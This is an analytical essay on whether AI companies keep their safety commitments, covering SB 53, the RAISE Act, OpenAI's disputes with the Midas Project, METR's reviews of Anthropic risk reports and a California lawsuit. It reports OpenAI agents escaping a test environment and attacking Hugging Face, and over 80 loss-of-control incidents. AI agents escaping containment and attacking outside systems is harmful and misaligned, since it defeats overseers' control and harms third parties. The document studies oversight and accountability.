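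Anthropic's change is the clearest case in which a company weakened a promise and gave its rivals' expected conduct as a reason. It fits the two-company example well, but that reason may not be the whole explanation. A promise to pause becomes harder to keep as a company's models get closer to being dangerous, so Anthropic might have weakened it even if it had trusted its rivals. Anthropic also changed a written commitment, and a company can relax its policy while keeping its safeguards. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

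### When a promise becomes law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, has changed the consequences of breaking such promises. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

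New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with a similar one in Illinois and describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

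*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because AI companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. The approach is flexible, but it only partly addresses a company's doubts about its rivals, because the law can make rivals keep their promises while letting them decide what to promise. A company that writes a strict framework also risks more violations than one that writes a vague framework.

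The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If one unit in the two-company example were worth $100 million, a $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would lower the threshold for complying only from 75% to 74.75%. Bad publicity and lawsuits could cost far more, so the law may still matter to companies that would barely notice the fine.

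### OpenAI and its own frameworks

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, said that this rating should have triggered special safeguards against deception, sabotage and similar behaviour, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

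OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it could also work independently over long periods. Its tests and its internal advisory group had found that this model couldn't. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

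OpenAI may have intended the narrower reading from the start. Still, it published its clarification in the safety report that accompanied the model, when following the broader reading would have been burdensome. Outsiders can't tell an honest clarification from a convenient one unless the company settles what a rule means before it has a product ready to release. According to Nolan, OpenAI defended itself by citing its wording and its tests, not what rivals had done.

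In May OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work and included practices beyond what the law required.

The Midas Project then alleged at least three more breaches. Under the new framework, OpenAI commits to assess each new model in all four categories and assign it a tier from one to three. OpenAI's safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness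 Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that this framework has no category for loss of control.

A missing tier, like a missing bias audit in New York City, doesn't prove that the work wasn't done, because OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. Whether that breaks the law could depend on how closely its framework commits it to publishing them. But assigning a tier to a model that has already gone through months of testing can't take long, so OpenAI probably didn't skip the task because it doubted the task was achievable. It seems at least as plausible that OpenAI carelessly divided the work between two overlapping frameworks as that it decided nobody would enforce the rule.

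The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues from these cases that companies seem to set aside a commitment when it conflicts with releasing a model. That may be right, but the group tracks violations, and a fair test would also count the releases that companies delayed to keep a commitment. The group and OpenAI are also on poor terms. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, says that during its legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. The documents needed to check the alleged violations are public, though, so readers don't have to trust either side.

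Neither news report describes a ruling on these allegations. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Events in the summer would also have given an OpenAI manager some reason to doubt that the state would act on SB 53. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said that the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

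But on 16 November the state sued OpenAI, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Even a manager who correctly judged SB 53 to be weak could have been wrong to conclude that nobody would punish the company.

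According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported. In August, before the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its models got past their controls, and it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

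The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $400,000, but a court could count violations differently. The state also wants orders making OpenAI change its conduct and give up any related profits, which could cost the company far more.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

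Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed several of them in 2026. Because METR is outside the company, its reviews come closer to measuring compliance than Anthropic's own statements do. But METR mainly judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, and a company can keep a promise to publish a report on time even if the report's argument is weak.

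In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and expected Anthropic to update the public version. In its later *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the evidence was generally represented clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places.

METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had concluded in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey showed little because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of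 the model.

Anthropic published its next report in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models still had limited capabilities. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

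In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic therefore gave a warning, but possibly a few months late.

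For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern and also a safety concern, since faster rivals add to the risk. But rivals can't use the removed evidence to check whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments, so their doubts may remain.

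Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to the policy itself, including updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A change may make a rule clearer, and the Future of Life Institute had asked for more precise thresholds. But anyone measuring a company's compliance has to choose between the old rule and the new one, and could get a different result from each.

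Companies' safety records are hard to judge partly because the field has few agreed measures. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or disprove, so talk of auditing them is premature. Missing documents and late disclosures are easier to count, so they make up much of the companies' records, but they may not be the failures that matter most for safety.

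### Whether the expectations explain the records

None of these records shows what individual engineers believed. The person who left the risk tiers out of a safety report may have expected a fine, thought the task was someone else's, or never read the framework. Nobody has published which of the letter's signatories worked on the tests that critics found inadequate. Even if OpenAI's leaders doubted that California would enforce SB 53, the engineers running a test might have followed every instruction they received.

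There are also too few companies for a comparison. If a researcher ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by how much their staff doubted enforcement and by how often each company broke its policy, the two rankings would have a one in six chance of matching exactly even if they were unrelated. The rankings would also depend on how much each company discloses. Anthropic lets METR examine its arguments and publish the weaknesses, so it has a longer list of documented faults than a company that allows no outside review.

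Too much changed at once for a simple before-and-after comparison to isolate the effect of SB 53. The law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February, and models became much more capable over the year. The attack on Hugging Face, the open letter and the lawsuit followed. If a company tests its models more carefully in December than it did in January, the cause could be the law, the models' greater capabilities, its rivals or embarrassment.

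After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra, and Altman told interviewers that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Neither company had a guarantee that its rivals would slow down too, so the episode counts against the strictest version of the doubt about rivals. Each may have guessed that the other would slow down, since both had reason to worry. Or the danger may have become so obvious that continuing was no longer in a company's interest 3, in which case it would slow down even if it expected no rival to do the same.

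The records show that competition affected the text of companies' safety policies, because the companies said so in those policies. The records also suggest that a company can want enforceable rules and still break existing ones. OpenAI asked California for a stronger law in August and, if the Midas Project is right, broke the current one with a release in September.

Embedded evaluators could run a better test. Before a release, they could confidentially ask the engineer responsible for each safety task how likely it is that anyone would notice if the task were skipped, and how likely rivals are to do the same task. They would later check whether the engineer had done it properly. Because the many tasks in a single release share the same law, company and competitors, those factors couldn't explain why engineers completed some tasks and neglected others. Differences in difficulty still might,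 so the evaluators would need to ask about difficulty too.
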